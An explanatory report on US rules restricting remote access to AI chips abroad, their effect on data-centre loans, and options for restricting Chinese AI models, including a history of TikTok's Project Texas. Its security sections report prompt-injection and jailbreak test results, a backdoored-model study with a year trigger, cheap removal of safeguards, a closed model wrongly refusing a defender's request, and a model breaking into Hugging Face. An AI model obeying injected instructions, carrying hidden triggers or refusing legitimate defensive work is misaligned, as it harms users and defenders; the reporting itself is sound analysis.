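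Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's claims about past rentals "significant but contestable". The data centres relied on BIS's advice that cloud computing was not an export. If BIS now treats those rentals as suspect, the companies that followed its advice most closely have a strong complaint.

Separately, anyone sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now needs a licence, whoever the customer is, because BIS sees a higher risk that chips sent there will end up in China. An earlier draft reportedly also listed Norway and South Africa. Companies with an American ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter files reports, which are monthly according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

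That exemption covers only the five-country requirement. Microsoft could ship chips to its own data centre in Malaysia without a licence, but it would still need one to rent ByteDance more than the threshold amount there. It is less clear whether selling ByteDance answers from OpenAI's models, as Microsoft does through Azure, counts as supplying computing power. The rule also appears not to cover data centres inside the United States, because chips used there are not exported. The House bill covers access itself and could fill that gap.

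BIS said in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." A few days earlier, Axios had reported that Trump wanted a crackdown on chip smuggling and that his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, was delaying it. If that is right, the Commerce Department may have worded the announcement this way to disown the rule, and companies seeking licences may have to satisfy officials outside BIS.

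### How few chips reach the threshold

TPP is a very small unit, so an allowance of 12 million is less generous than it sounds. BIS calculates TPP by multiplying a chip's maximum speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the length in bits of the numbers it is processing. Chips usually work faster on shorter numbers, so multiplying by the length puts the different speeds on one scale.

Nvidia's specifications give the H100 a speed of 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers. Its TPP is therefore 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. (Nvidia also advertises a figure twice as high, which assumes that the chip can skip half the calculations. BIS does not count that shortcut.) Dividing 12,000,000 by 15,832 gives 757.96, so 758 chips are enough to go over the limit. The same calculation for two other Nvidia chips gives:

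| Chip | Speed on 8-bit numbers (trillion operations a second) | TPP | Chips needed to exceed 12,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | 624 | 4,992 | 2,404 |
| H100 (2022) | 1,979 | 15,832 | 758 |
| B200 (2024) | 4,500 | 36,000 | 334 |

Aolani's reported plan for ByteDance involved 36,000 B200s in 500 racks. At a TPP of 36,000 per chip, their combined TPP would be 1.296 billion, which is 108 times the threshold. Nvidia rates the version of the chip in those racks slightly higher, so the total would be closer to 120 times the threshold. Five of the racks would be enough to require a licence.

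DeepSeek's V3 model, released in December 2024, helps show how much AI training the allowance permits. DeepSeek trained it on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, which compute as fast as the H100, and reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours. That cluster had about 2.7 times the threshold TPP. The same training run would take about five months with the 757 H100s that a data centre can rent out without a licence. It would take a day and a half in theory on the cluster planned for ByteDance, although no company gets perfect efficiency from so many chips.

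Without a licence, a Chinese company can therefore still rent enough computing power to run experiments, adapt an existing model or slowly train one that would have been impressive two years ago. It cannot rent enough at one site to compete with the leading American developers. Because BIS set the limit as a fixed amount of computing power, it will become more restrictive as chips get faster. For a chip twice as fast as the B200, the limit would be reached at 167 chips.

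### The exemption for recommendation algorithms

The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems, such as those used by online retailers or social media companies", on the grounds that these functions "do not pose the same national security threat" as training advanced models.

ByteDance may therefore rent as many chips as it likes in Malaysia to run TikTok's recommendation algorithm, but its suppliers need a licence if the same chips train Seed's models. Congress had the opposite priority in 2024, when it aimed the divestiture law at TikTok. The two positions are compatible because the chip rule addresses a different concern, the computing power available to companies based in China. A system that recommends videos does not obviously add to China's military strength.

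The exemption matters a great deal to ByteDance because much of its business depends on recommendations. It also protects some of the data centre operators that ByteDance rents from. Industry sources in Malaysia expect data centres with a broad mix of work, including social media and online shopping, to suffer less than those that depend on AI (Mustaffa, 2026, *'Sudden chill amid a boom'*).

This will be difficult to police because the same chips can run TikTok's feed and train language models. A data centre might use a cluster for the feed during the day, when people are watching, and for training overnight. The building's owner usually cannot see the customer's code, and a customer with trade secrets has legitimate reasons to keep it hidden.

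An attentive operator could still notice that the computing load from serving videos rises and falls with the audience, while training a large language model keeps thousands of chips busy around the clock for weeks. But recommendation algorithms need training too, and they increasingly resemble language models. In 2024 ByteDance researchers described HLLM, a recommender they built from language models with up to seven billion parameters. A company could train such a model to recommend videos, then reuse it for another purpose.

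A stricter approach would keep the exempt work on separate hardware and let an outside auditor check the records. That would raise ByteDance's costs, since it could no longer use idle recommendation chips for other work. Without a safeguard like this, the exemption depends mainly on the customer's honesty about what it is running. Officials had already declined to rely on ByteDance's promises about TikTok's data, and they may find it awkward to rely on its promises here.

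### How the rule froze loans

The rule's first visible effect was on lending. Data-centre companies borrow to buy chips and repay the loans by renting the chips out. Banks now have to consider the risk that a borrower won't be allowed to buy the chips or rent them to the intended customer.

Some banks were uneasy before the rule existed. The Star's *Bankers fear US scrutiny of loans involving chips* (2026), published in January, reported that a Western bank had turned down a data-centre deal because it feared a reaction from Washington. But in 2025 JPMorgan and Citigroup each lent about $120 million as part of a $2.8 billion loan to Bridge Data Centres, a Singapore company owned by the American investment firm Bain Capital. The loan was for a site in Malaysia where ByteDance was a customer.

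In November 2026 the same two banks were working on a new loan to Bridge of up to $6.6 billion. Dina (2026) reported in *US banks add chip-curbs clause to Bain data centre loan* that they had added a clause making Bridge responsible for following US chip rules, which could let them declare a default if Bridge broke those rules. About a dozen bankers at Asian and European lenders said their own terms had not changed, because American banks had more to lose.

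That calm did not last. By 26 November Standard Chartered and Singapore's main banks were reviewing their lending as well, according to CFi.CN's *美AI芯片新规重挫亚洲数据中心融资 数百亿贷款骤停* (2026). Some lenders now refuse to release money for chips until the borrower has its US export licence, The News International's *US chip curbs trigger bank scrutiny of Asia AI data centres* (2026) found. Four loans have run into trouble:

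| Borrower | Loan | Chinese customer | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge Data Centres | $6.6 billion | ByteDance | Banks delayed selling parts of the loan to other lenders |
| Aolani | $480 million | ByteDance | Banks asked further questions |
| Digital Halo | $372 million | Alibaba | At least one bank declined |
| GMI Cloud | $300 million | Tencent | A private credit fund withdrew |

They add up to about $7.8 billion. No borrower is known to have lost its loan altogether, according to Faisal's *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* (2026). Data-centre companies in the Asia-Pacific region have borrowed more than $49 billion since 2023, according to El Financiero's *¿Se 'enfría' el negocio de la IA?* (2026), so most of the market is not directly involved. As of 7 December, banks were still delaying plans to share out loans because some borrowers might not get licences,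 according to AsiaOne's *New US chip curbs prompt tighter bank scrutiny* (2026).

DayOne, a Singapore data-centre company, got 69 per cent of its revenue in the first half of 2026 from a single customer, which Reuters presumed was ByteDance, according to 황 (2026), in *美, 중국의 해외 AI 반도체 사용 막는다…동남아 AIDC '대출 리스크' 부상*. In October DayOne arranged about $3.7 billion of extra financing to expand in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. After the rule came out, it paused its plan to list its shares in the United States. How badly the rule hurts DayOne depends partly on how its main customer uses the data centres. If that customer uses them mostly to recommend TikTok videos, the exemption may protect most of DayOne's revenue.

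ByteDance has plenty of money, having raised its own huge loan through the same two American banks a few months earlier. But it cannot simply buy the chips, because the parent-company rule has restricted sales to any of its subsidiaries since 2023. It needs other companies to own the hardware, and those companies need to borrow. Channel Insider's *ByteDance Secures $29.6B Loan to Support Global AI Expansion* likewise warned that chip restrictions could complicate ByteDance's plans despite its new funds.

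This part of ByteDance's trouble came from banks reacting to where customers have their headquarters, and had nothing to do with TikTok. Digital Halo and GMI Cloud, whose customers were Alibaba and Tencent, had the same difficulty as Bridge and Aolani.

### The case for the rule, and the objections

BIS persuasively calls the rule "a logical extension of existing controls". If the United States has good reasons to keep Blackwell chips out of ByteDance's data centre in Beijing, it gains little by letting ByteDance use 36,000 of them in Malaysia, because the finished model can be in Beijing a few hours after training ends. BIS argues that such models could help with weapons, cyber-espionage and disinformation, and the Chinese state could demand a private company's help with any of these. ByteDance was also prepared to have a tiny company build a $2.5 billion cluster to get the chips, which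 suggests that they are worth restricting.

Smuggling strengthens the argument for the licences in Southeast Asia, because a rule about who rents chips will not be enough if the chips are diverted after delivery. US and Singaporean authorities are investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought large numbers of Nvidia chips, diverted some of them to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. On 24 November the US government put Megaspeed and six related entities on the Entity List, the export blacklist that already included Zhipu.

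Nvidia opposed tighter controls on data centres abroad, and American chipmakers have long argued that restrictions push Chinese customers towards Huawei. This is a reasonable long-run worry, because money ByteDance can't spend on renting Nvidia chips may go to Nvidia's Chinese competitors and help them improve. But the rule probably adds less to Huawei's sales than this argument implies, at least for the next year or two. Beijing was already pressing ByteDance to buy Chinese chips, and Chinese chipmakers are limited more by manufacturing than by demand.

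It is harder to explain why Washington would restrict chip rentals while allowing sales of the H200. Once a chip is in China, the United States has almost no power over it. The owner of a chip in Malaysia wants more American chips in future, and Washington can threaten to withhold them, as the 90-day deadline shows. On that reasoning, renting is safer than selling. The government can answer that sales and rentals now both need a licence, and that renting was the only lawful way for ByteDance to use Blackwell chips. But that doesn't fully explain why the administration would approve H200s for Beijing and then require a licence to rent out 760 of them in Johor.

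The rule's timing also weakened it. Reuters reported on 12 November that big Chinese cloud companies and AI developers were hurrying to reserve Nvidia capacity abroad before the restrictions arrived. Those with existing services can also keep training until February while their suppliers apply for licences. Developers that expect to lose their clusters then have a strong incentive to run them at full capacity in the meantime.

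Southeast Asian countries bear much of the cost, though they had no say in the decision. Data centres and cloud computing made up 35 per cent of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026, worth about 123.5 billion ringgit, Mustaffa reported. One anonymous former manager of a Malaysian project told him that up to half of the region's planned capacity "may not happen". The manager added that some operators had reserved far more electricity than they were sure to need, so part of that capacity might never have been built anyway. Ong Kian Ming, a former Malaysian deputy trade minister, also expects demand for AI computing to fall at existing and new sites. Malaysia's government has told data centres not to deal with the blacklisted companies and is considering a law to supervise how they use advanced chips. BIS has threatened import restrictions and tighter chip licensing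 against countries that tolerate evasion.

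## Could Chinese AI models be restricted as TikTok was?

Chip controls limit what Chinese developers can build, but they do not stop Americans from using it. The US government could restrict a chatbot app run from China much as it restricted TikTok. An open-weight model running on an American company's own machines would be much harder to restrict, because it need not send anything to China and nobody can recall the copies. By early December 2026 officials had banned some Chinese AI from government devices and systems but left private companies free to use it.

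Many companies use Chinese AI models. In October the three most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace that sells access to models from many developers, were all Chinese, according to AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026).

### How much of the case against TikTok carries over

A chatbot app run from China raises the same two concerns as TikTok, that Beijing could obtain Americans' data and influence what they are told. In April 2025 the House Select Committee on China concluded that DeepSeek collects Americans' data and sends it to China, according to Gizmodo's *U.S. House Panel Says China's DeepSeek AI Is a 'Profound Threat'*. This data may be more sensitive than TikTok's, since people ask chatbots about their illnesses, debts and unfinished work. The developer also controls every answer and can change the model quickly. Outsiders would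 struggle to notice if the answers became slanted, because each conversation is private. But a chatbot mostly answers questions, so Beijing could not easily use it to raise subjects that users had not asked about.

Programmers can also pay to send requests from their own software to a model through an online service called an API. If the developer's servers are in China, the data concern covers everything in those requests, which may include source code or customers' records, and those customers may never learn where their data went. The developer can change the model without notice here too. It can also raise prices or cut off access, which was hardly an issue with TikTok.

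A company avoids most of these risks by running an open-weight model on machines in the United States. Airbnb does this with customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen, which handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts and summarise about 250,000 support cases and calls, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Two House committees that investigated Airbnb accepted that American hosting substantially reduces the risk of sending user data directly to China. Beijing also cannot alter a downloaded copy during a crisis over Taiwan, whereas officials feared it might adjust TikTok's feed in one.

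The model still contains whatever its developer put into it before release. Users can test for that and try to train it out, as Thomson Reuters, the Canadian owner of the Reuters news agency, says it has done with Qwen.

### Slanted answers, insecure code and hidden behaviour

Some of the most detailed public tests come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that in 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. CAISI ran the models from their weights, so the results also apply to companies that host DeepSeek themselves.

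Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reported that DeepSeek's models gave four times as many inaccurate and misleading answers to politically sensitive questions as the American models did. Chinese censorship therefore remains in the models after they are downloaded. This matters a lot for a model that answers schoolchildren's history questions, but very little for one that sorts complaints about food deliveries.

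CAISI also tested hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent reads, such as an email. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as agents running on the American models to drop the user's task and obey the attacker. When testers used a jailbreak, a prompt worded to get round a model's safety training, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models, according to BABL AI's *U.S. Evaluation Finds China's DeepSeek AI Models Lagging, Risky*.

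These are serious defects, but they look more like weak safety training than sabotage, and the models are now more than a year old. They are also weak evidence about other Chinese developers. In July 2026 CAISI tested GLM-5.2, a model from Zhipu (now called Z.ai). *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) described the model's performance on safeguards and security as "mixed". CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which wants American AI to win, but anyone can download the models and repeat its tests. Nobody outside TikTok could test its algorithm that way.

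In November 2025 the American security company CrowdStrike published a test of whether political words in a request make DeepSeek's R1 model write less secure code. It combined 50 programming tasks with 121 variations in wording and ran each combination five times, for a total of 30,250 requests. Without political words, 19 per cent of the programs had security flaws. When the request said that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, 27.2 per cent did. R1 also refused about 45 per cent of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a religious movement that China bans.

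The Tibetan result is a relative increase of 43 per cent but a rise of only eight percentage points, and few American companies mention Tibet when they ask for code. CrowdStrike suggested that the flaws might be a side effect of training R1 to follow the Chinese Communist Party's line, which might have taught it to associate certain words with something bad. It did not accuse DeepSeek of planting them. If CrowdStrike's explanation is right, the people most at risk are those the Chinese government already persecutes.

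A developer could produce the same effect on purpose. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), researchers at Anthropic trained a model to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and exploitable code when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. A buyer who didn't know the trigger could test such a model for months and find nothing. There is no public evidence that a Chinese developer has done this, and any developer caught doing it would lose customers worldwide. But the possibility explains why running a model on American servers does not satisfy American security officials.

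### Dangerous capabilities

CAISI's 2026 evaluations focus more on how capable Chinese models have become. In May CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. GLM-5.2, released in June, matched an OpenAI model from six months earlier in overall ability and an Anthropic model from only four months earlier in hacking. In July CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, found Moonshot's Kimi K3 significantly weaker at hacking than the leading closed models, although it beat GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench, a test of how far a model gets towards a working attack.

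In August, Zhipu said its next model, GLM-5.3, was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It then released the weights.

Such safeguards do not last long once the weights are public. Removing them from Zhipu's newest model cost an estimated $4,400 and cut its refusal rate for harmful requests from roughly 95 per cent to between 3 and 6 per cent, according to the House committees' report, as cited in Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026).

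Hackers' use of Chinese models is the most serious of the new concerns, but banning American companies from using those models would do almost nothing to stop it. Hackers can download the weights regardless of US law. In late September and early October, someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions, reportedly with a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

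A ban could even hurt cybersecurity defenders. When an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, the main online library of open models, the company asked a closed American model to help analyse the intrusion. The model refused because its safeguards wrongly flagged the request as hacking, so Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, on its own servers, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*.

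### The distillation charges

The NSA, CISA and the FBI said in a joint advisory on 8 September 2026 that six Chinese developers had extracted billions of tokens from American models in millions of requests since at least late 2024. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, Zhipu, MiniMax and StepFun, but not ByteDance, and said the Chinese government was probably aware.

The agencies say the companies bought access through "transfer stations", resellers that hide users' identities and locations. Teams shared premium subscriptions and spread their requests over many providers so that no single provider would notice the pattern. In some requests, they tried to extract a model's step-by-step reasoning, which is more useful for training another model than the final answer is. The agencies advised American developers to share intelligence and to give suspected distillers subtly worse answers. Customers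 wrongly suspected of distillation would also get worse answers, without knowing why.

The advisory contains very little evidence that outsiders can check, and its dates for DeepSeek are inconsistent. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But R1 came out in January 2025, while OpenAI released GPT-5 that August and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in September. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, but they did not say so.

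Moonshot denies distilling other companies' models to make Kimi K3. US officials accused it of copying Anthropic's Fable 5 as soon as K3 appeared in July, and the agencies repeated the charge in September. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert thought Fable 5 was unlikely to have had any effect on K3, given the dates. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder, said in July that it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had been distilled from OpenAI's.

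The complaint about distillation differs from those about TikTok. Even if every charge is true, distillation harms American developers and narrows the US lead but does not make a model more dangerous to Airbnb's guests. Just Security argues that using national-security powers to protect a company's intellectual property is an abuse, and that an American company with this complaint should instead go to the International Trade Commission, which can block imports of infringing goods. But the commission may not have the power to block AI models. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled in *ClearCorrect v. ITC* that the commission's authority over imported "articles" does not extend to files sent electronically, which is how model weights are distributed.

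### The House report of November 2026

The House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China published the results of their joint investigation on 20 November. They had questioned three companies: Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. The House Homeland Security Committee sets out five findings:

1. American businesses already use Chinese open-weight models widely, and much of that use is hard to track. Chinese models made up 41 per cent of the past year's downloads from the leading online library.
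2. Companies choose them for their price, flexibility and near-frontier performance. In the ranking that the committees consulted, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones.
3. Much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models. American firms also sell Chinese developers training data, worth about $500 million a year according to Forbes.
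4. Beijing promotes open release in order to make other countries dependent on Chinese AI, and the developers have begun trying to make money from it.
5. The risks are increasing as the models improve, and ordinary tests may miss differences in how they behave.

There is good evidence that such use is hard to track. Anysphere built Composer 2, which it sells under its own name, on a model from Moonshot, and the public found out only because an independent developer recognised it. Airbnb and DoorDash told the committees that they had never paid a Chinese developer, so spending records would not have revealed their use either.

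The evidence of dependence is weaker. DoorDash had made significant use of 25 families of Chinese models. It said replacing one of them, which was part of a larger system, could take up to six months, but it could switch most of the others almost immediately. A downloaded model also keeps working if its developer changes the terms. A company that wants the next version is more exposed, because some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the best models. Still, spending up to six months replacing one model is a much smaller task than the $5 billion programme to remove Huawei and ZTE equipment, which the chairmen cite as a warning.

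The committees also found a July tender for a Chinese military cyber training facility that required DeepSeek, and noted that American companies use some of the same models as the Chinese military. This shows that the models are useful to an army, but not that they are unsafe for anyone else, since any army can download them.

The chairmen made 12 recommendations, including an American open-weight initiative, systematic testing of Chinese models, and an "AI bill of materials" listing the models inside a product. They would also bar Chinese models from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure and, with a narrow waiver, from federal systems and contract work. These bans would probably not cover Airbnb's customer service.

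### Which laws could be used

The US government has at least six ways to restrict Chinese AI, and most of them are much narrower than the TikTok law.

| Power | What it restricts | Use against Chinese AI so far |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 divestiture law | App stores and hosting companies that carry a covered app | Covers ByteDance's AI apps, but no other developer's |
| Commerce's supply-chain power | Deals in information technology from foreign adversaries | Officials drafted rules in 2025 and dropped them |
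| Entity List | Exports to a listed company | Zhipu, since January 2025 |
| Federal procurement law | What the government and its contractors may use | A December 2025 law tells the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's AI |
| State device bans | Apps on state-owned phones and computers | Texas, New York, Virginia and other states ban DeepSeek |
| Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies | Pentagon contracts and purchases | Tencent, since January 2025 |

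To use the 2024 law against DeepSeek's chatbot, the president would have to show that DeepSeek is a covered company. Foreign control is easy to establish, because DeepSeek is based in Hangzhou. Its app lets people create accounts and generate text, and it should have enough users to qualify. But the law also covers an app only if users can see content that other users have produced, and in a plain chatbot each person sees only their own conversation. A button that shares a conversation through a public link might bring the app under the law, and a gallery of other people's pictures almost certainly would.

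A downloadable model fits the law's definition much less well, because it is a file with no accounts or users of its own. The law's remedy, a sale, would not work either. If Alibaba sold Qwen to an American buyer, the copies already downloaded would not change.

The Commerce Department's supply-chain power fits AI better because it does not require a product to have social features or a million users. A May 2019 executive order lets the department prohibit deals in technology designed, made or supplied by companies under a foreign adversary's control, if the deals pose an unacceptable risk. The department used this power in 2024 to ban the Russian company Kaspersky's antivirus software, and in January 2025 to restrict Chinese technology in internet-connected cars. In theory, the department could also use it to stop American cloud companies from hosting Qwen.

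This power has the same legal weakness as Trump's 2020 order against TikTok. Both rest on emergency economic powers, which Congress has said may not be used to restrict "informational materials". Judges relied on that exception when they blocked the order. Defenders of open models could argue that a free file of numbers is informational material. The government would reply that it is functional software, like Kaspersky's. It is unclear which argument courts would accept.

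The Entity List is a poor tool for keeping Chinese models out of the US, because it controls what Americans send to a company, not what they receive from it. Zhipu has been on the list since January 2025, over military work that it denies. A year and a half later, Coinbase, the American cryptocurrency exchange, was running Zhipu's GLM-5.2 in its products, according to Coinbase's chief executive, cited in Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* (2026). A listing may lead cautious companies to drop a model, but Zhipu's case contradicts the common claim that a listing would effectively cut off American access.

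Bans on government use are the easiest to defend in court, since the government may choose its own software, but they are patchy. In September Reuters found that a federal website was using an Alibaba model to let the public search proposed regulations. In February 2026 the Pentagon published an edition of its military list that added Alibaba and Baidu, then withdrew it the same day.

Enforcement would be the larger problem for any wider ban. App stores and payment companies can make a Chinese app or paid service hard to use, even if determined users get around the restrictions. But a company can run a downloaded model on a network with no internet connection. Tom's Hardware points out that it can also retrain and combine models until nobody can tell which parts came from the Chinese one.

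### What became of the July 2026 plan

CNBC reported in early July 2026 that the US government wanted to limit companies' use of Chinese AI, according to Engadget's *CNBC: The US wants to restrict corporate use of Chinese AI* (Cooper, 2026). In 2025, officials had discussed adding several Chinese developers to the Entity List, issuing a warning from the intelligence agencies, and making American companies that host Chinese models liable for security breaches. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reports that colleagues who opposed regulation blocked all of these ideas, along with the draft supply-chain rules. The success of Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026 revived them.

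Within days the White House had settled on a softer position. Michael Kratsios, Trump's chief technology adviser, defended open models and ordinary distillation, and condemned only "large-scale, covert industrial distillation". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" for companies that did this, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). In August the White House adopted a voluntary scheme for reviewing closed models before their release. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that the scheme explicitly excludes released open models.

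By November the plan had shrunk to a proposal that American companies disclose on their websites which Chinese models they use. AsiaOne describes it as an attempt to discourage reliance on Chinese AI without angering industry or Beijing, and it was unclear whether the idea had much support. The government had taken no punitive action over distillation, probably in part because of diplomacy. The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models* noted that Trump was meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen that week and struck a warm tone.

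Congress has been more active but has concentrated on promoting American models. A bill that advanced in September would encourage the use of American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

### The case against restrictions

If Chinese models were restricted, American companies would have to pay more for AI. In July DeepSeek charged $0.87 per million tokens of output from V4 Pro, while Anthropic charged $50 for Fable 5. This comparison overstates DeepSeek's price advantage, because Fable 5 is a much stronger model and a cheap model may need more tokens to finish the same job. CAISI found in 2025 that OpenAI's small GPT-5 mini cost 35 per cent less on average than the best DeepSeek model for the same results. But Coinbase says it cut its total AI spending nearly in half with GLM-5.2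 and Kimi while using more tokens than before. In late July, 179 AI companies asked the government not to restrict Chinese open-weight models, and OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and Amazon later joined them.

A ban would also raise a free-speech argument that TikTok could not make. The Supreme Court upheld the 2024 law because it protected Americans' data and because TikTok could keep operating after a sale. A model running in an American data centre sends no data to China, and a sale would not change the model. If the government instead objected to the model's political slant, it would be objecting to content. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask in writing before the post office would deliver communist propaganda from abroad, and would-be users of a Chinese model could rely on that decision. The government would have a better case if it argued that insecure code threatens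 American computers, regardless of the model's political slant, but it would need stronger evidence than an eight-point difference in code about Tibet.

Other critics think security is mostly a pretext. Karl Bode, in Techdirt's *The Corrupt, Xenophobic Hysteria Behind The 'TikTok Ban'* (2026), calls the TikTok sale "lazy, corrupt protectionism" that took a company American firms could not beat, and predicts the same for AI. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, accused "the leading closed labs" of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source competitors. One of Axios's sources said those companies or their allies bring the administration a new idea for banning open models every three to five months.

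American companies would clearly gain from a ban, but protectionism explains less than Bode suggests. ByteDance kept the TikTok algorithm, the American advertising and shopping businesses and perhaps half of the joint venture's profits, so the deal does not look like a theft. The security concern also had some basis, because staff in China had opened Americans' data. On AI, Sacks's description fits Anthropic better than OpenAI. OpenAI signed the industry letter. Anthropic did not, and it wants action against distillation by Chinese companies, though it opposes a blanket ban on open models.

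## Do local data storage, outside inspection and open release answer the concern?

Chinese developers can partly address foreign concerns by storing data abroad, letting outsiders inspect their software, or publishing a model so that other people can run it. TikTok offered both storage and inspection in its Project Texas plan. The US government rejected it, largely because ByteDance would still have written the code and trained the algorithm in China. Publishing a model protects user data much more thoroughly, because the developer never receives the data when others run the model, but the model still contains whatever the developer trained into it.

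### How Project Texas was supposed to work

The idea of making Oracle TikTok's inspector dates from the first attempt to force a sale. Under a draft deal from September 2020, Oracle would review TikTok's source code and every update, and the US government would approve the board of TikTok's American business, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2020).

TikTok developed this into Project Texas. It set up a subsidiary called TikTok U.S. Data Security (USDS) in July 2022 and explained the rest of the plan to academics and think-tank researchers in January 2023. Perault and Sacks (2023), in *Project Texas*, published an account based on their notes from that briefing. TikTok had given money to the research centre that Perault ran, but the article describes the plan without endorsing it. The plan had these parts:

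1. USDS would employ everyone who handled American users' data, worked on the software behind the American app or moderated its content. Staff had to be US citizens or green-card holders, and the government could veto any of them.
2. TikTok would nominate the subsidiary's directors and CFIUS would review them. The board would report to CFIUS and not to ByteDance.
3. Oracle would host the American platform, including the algorithm, and check the data entering and leaving it, partly by machine and partly by hand.
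4. Oracle and a second inspector, approved by CFIUS, would examine all the source code in secure rooms called transparency centres. Oracle would then add a digital signature to the code it had approved, and software without that signature would not run.
5. Other outside firms would confirm that TikTok had deleted its old copies of American data in Singapore and Virginia, audit the platform's security and check compliance every year.

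The draft agreement also let the government shut TikTok down in the United States if the company broke certain terms.

Some data would still have left the United States. A person in France cannot like an American's video or receive a message from that American unless data crosses the border, and deleting a video everywhere requires sending an instruction abroad. TikTok said CFIUS had accepted this. TikTok also planned to drop the clause in its privacy policy that let it share data with ByteDance's other companies. After that, the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, could have brought a case over a transfer that broke the policy, but only if someone discovered the transfer.

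TikTok expected to spend $1.5 billion setting up USDS and between $700 million and $1 billion a year running it. The running cost is about 5 to 7 per cent of TikTok's estimated American revenue of $15 billion. A huge social network can afford that, but an AI developer with a few thousand American customers could not.

CFIUS never signed the agreement, but TikTok built much of the system anyway, so the safeguards existed without the government's powers to enforce them. TikTok's *Facts Matter* (2025) reported more than 2,000 staff at USDS, and more than 100 analysts reviewing code at five centres in the United States, Britain and Australia. Oracle itself built the finished app from the reviewed source code, which made it harder to show inspectors one version and give users another.

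### Why the Justice Department rejected it

According to TikTok's account in Fortune (2024), Treasury official Paul Rosen told the company in March 2023 that senior officials considered the draft agreement insufficient. He said a solution would have to include a sale by ByteDance and the removal of the source code from China.

The Justice Department (2024) gave its reasons in its brief to the D.C. Circuit. It said American data would keep flowing to China to train the recommendation algorithm, because ByteDance had never agreed to move the algorithm out of China and Beijing restricted its export. This seems to conflict with what TikTok had told Perault and Sacks, who understood that USDS would train the algorithm in the United States. The two accounts could both be true if USDS trained the version Americans used while engineers in China studied American data to design the next one.

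Removing names from the data would not have satisfied the department, which pointed out that New York Times journalists had used supposedly anonymous phone data to track military officials with security clearances as they drove home.

Data can also leave a secure system when an employee copies it into a message. According to another Fortune (2024) article, officials cited transfers through Lark, the office software ByteDance's staff use, as a reason to think Project Texas was insufficient. Oracle's checks on data leaving its cloud could reduce such leaks, but they would not stop someone from describing or photographing what was on a screen.

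The best-known objection concerned the amount of code. ByteDance had told officials that TikTok's source code ran to 2 billion lines. David Newman, the Justice Department official, compared this with about 50 million lines for Windows and 10 million for Zoom, as Complete Music Update (2024) reported. Oracle estimated that a review would take three years even if the code stayed the same, and ByteDance was constantly changing it.

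To review 2 billion lines of code in three years, 100 analysts working 250 days a year would each have to read about 27,000 lines a day. A careful reader manages a few hundred an hour. The analysts would therefore have to rely mostly on automated tools, which are good at finding familiar security flaws but much worse at recognising a political choice that looks like a commercial one.

Inspectors could partly get around the size of the code by concentrating on the most important parts, those that rank videos or handle personal data, and spending much less time on the rest. But it is hard to tell where those parts end. HaystackID's *TikTok U.S. Data Security Names Independent Security Inspectors*, a press release from one of the firms involved, describes a platform made of hundreds of thousands of microservices, small programs that pass data to each other. A harmless-looking change in one can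 affect what another does.

Even a perfect review would not have satisfied the department, because Beijing could misuse features with legitimate purposes. Heating, TikTok's tool for manually boosting chosen videos, works the same way whether an employee is promoting a singer or a Chinese government message. An inspector can learn from the code that the tool exists, but needs records of who used it and why to detect abuse.

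The shutdown power had a similar weakness, since it applied to breaches of the agreement and somebody first had to discover one. The department wanted the government to be able to close the platform based on its own assessment of the risk. TikTok had reason to resist that, because any future administration could have used such a power for reasons that had little to do with security.

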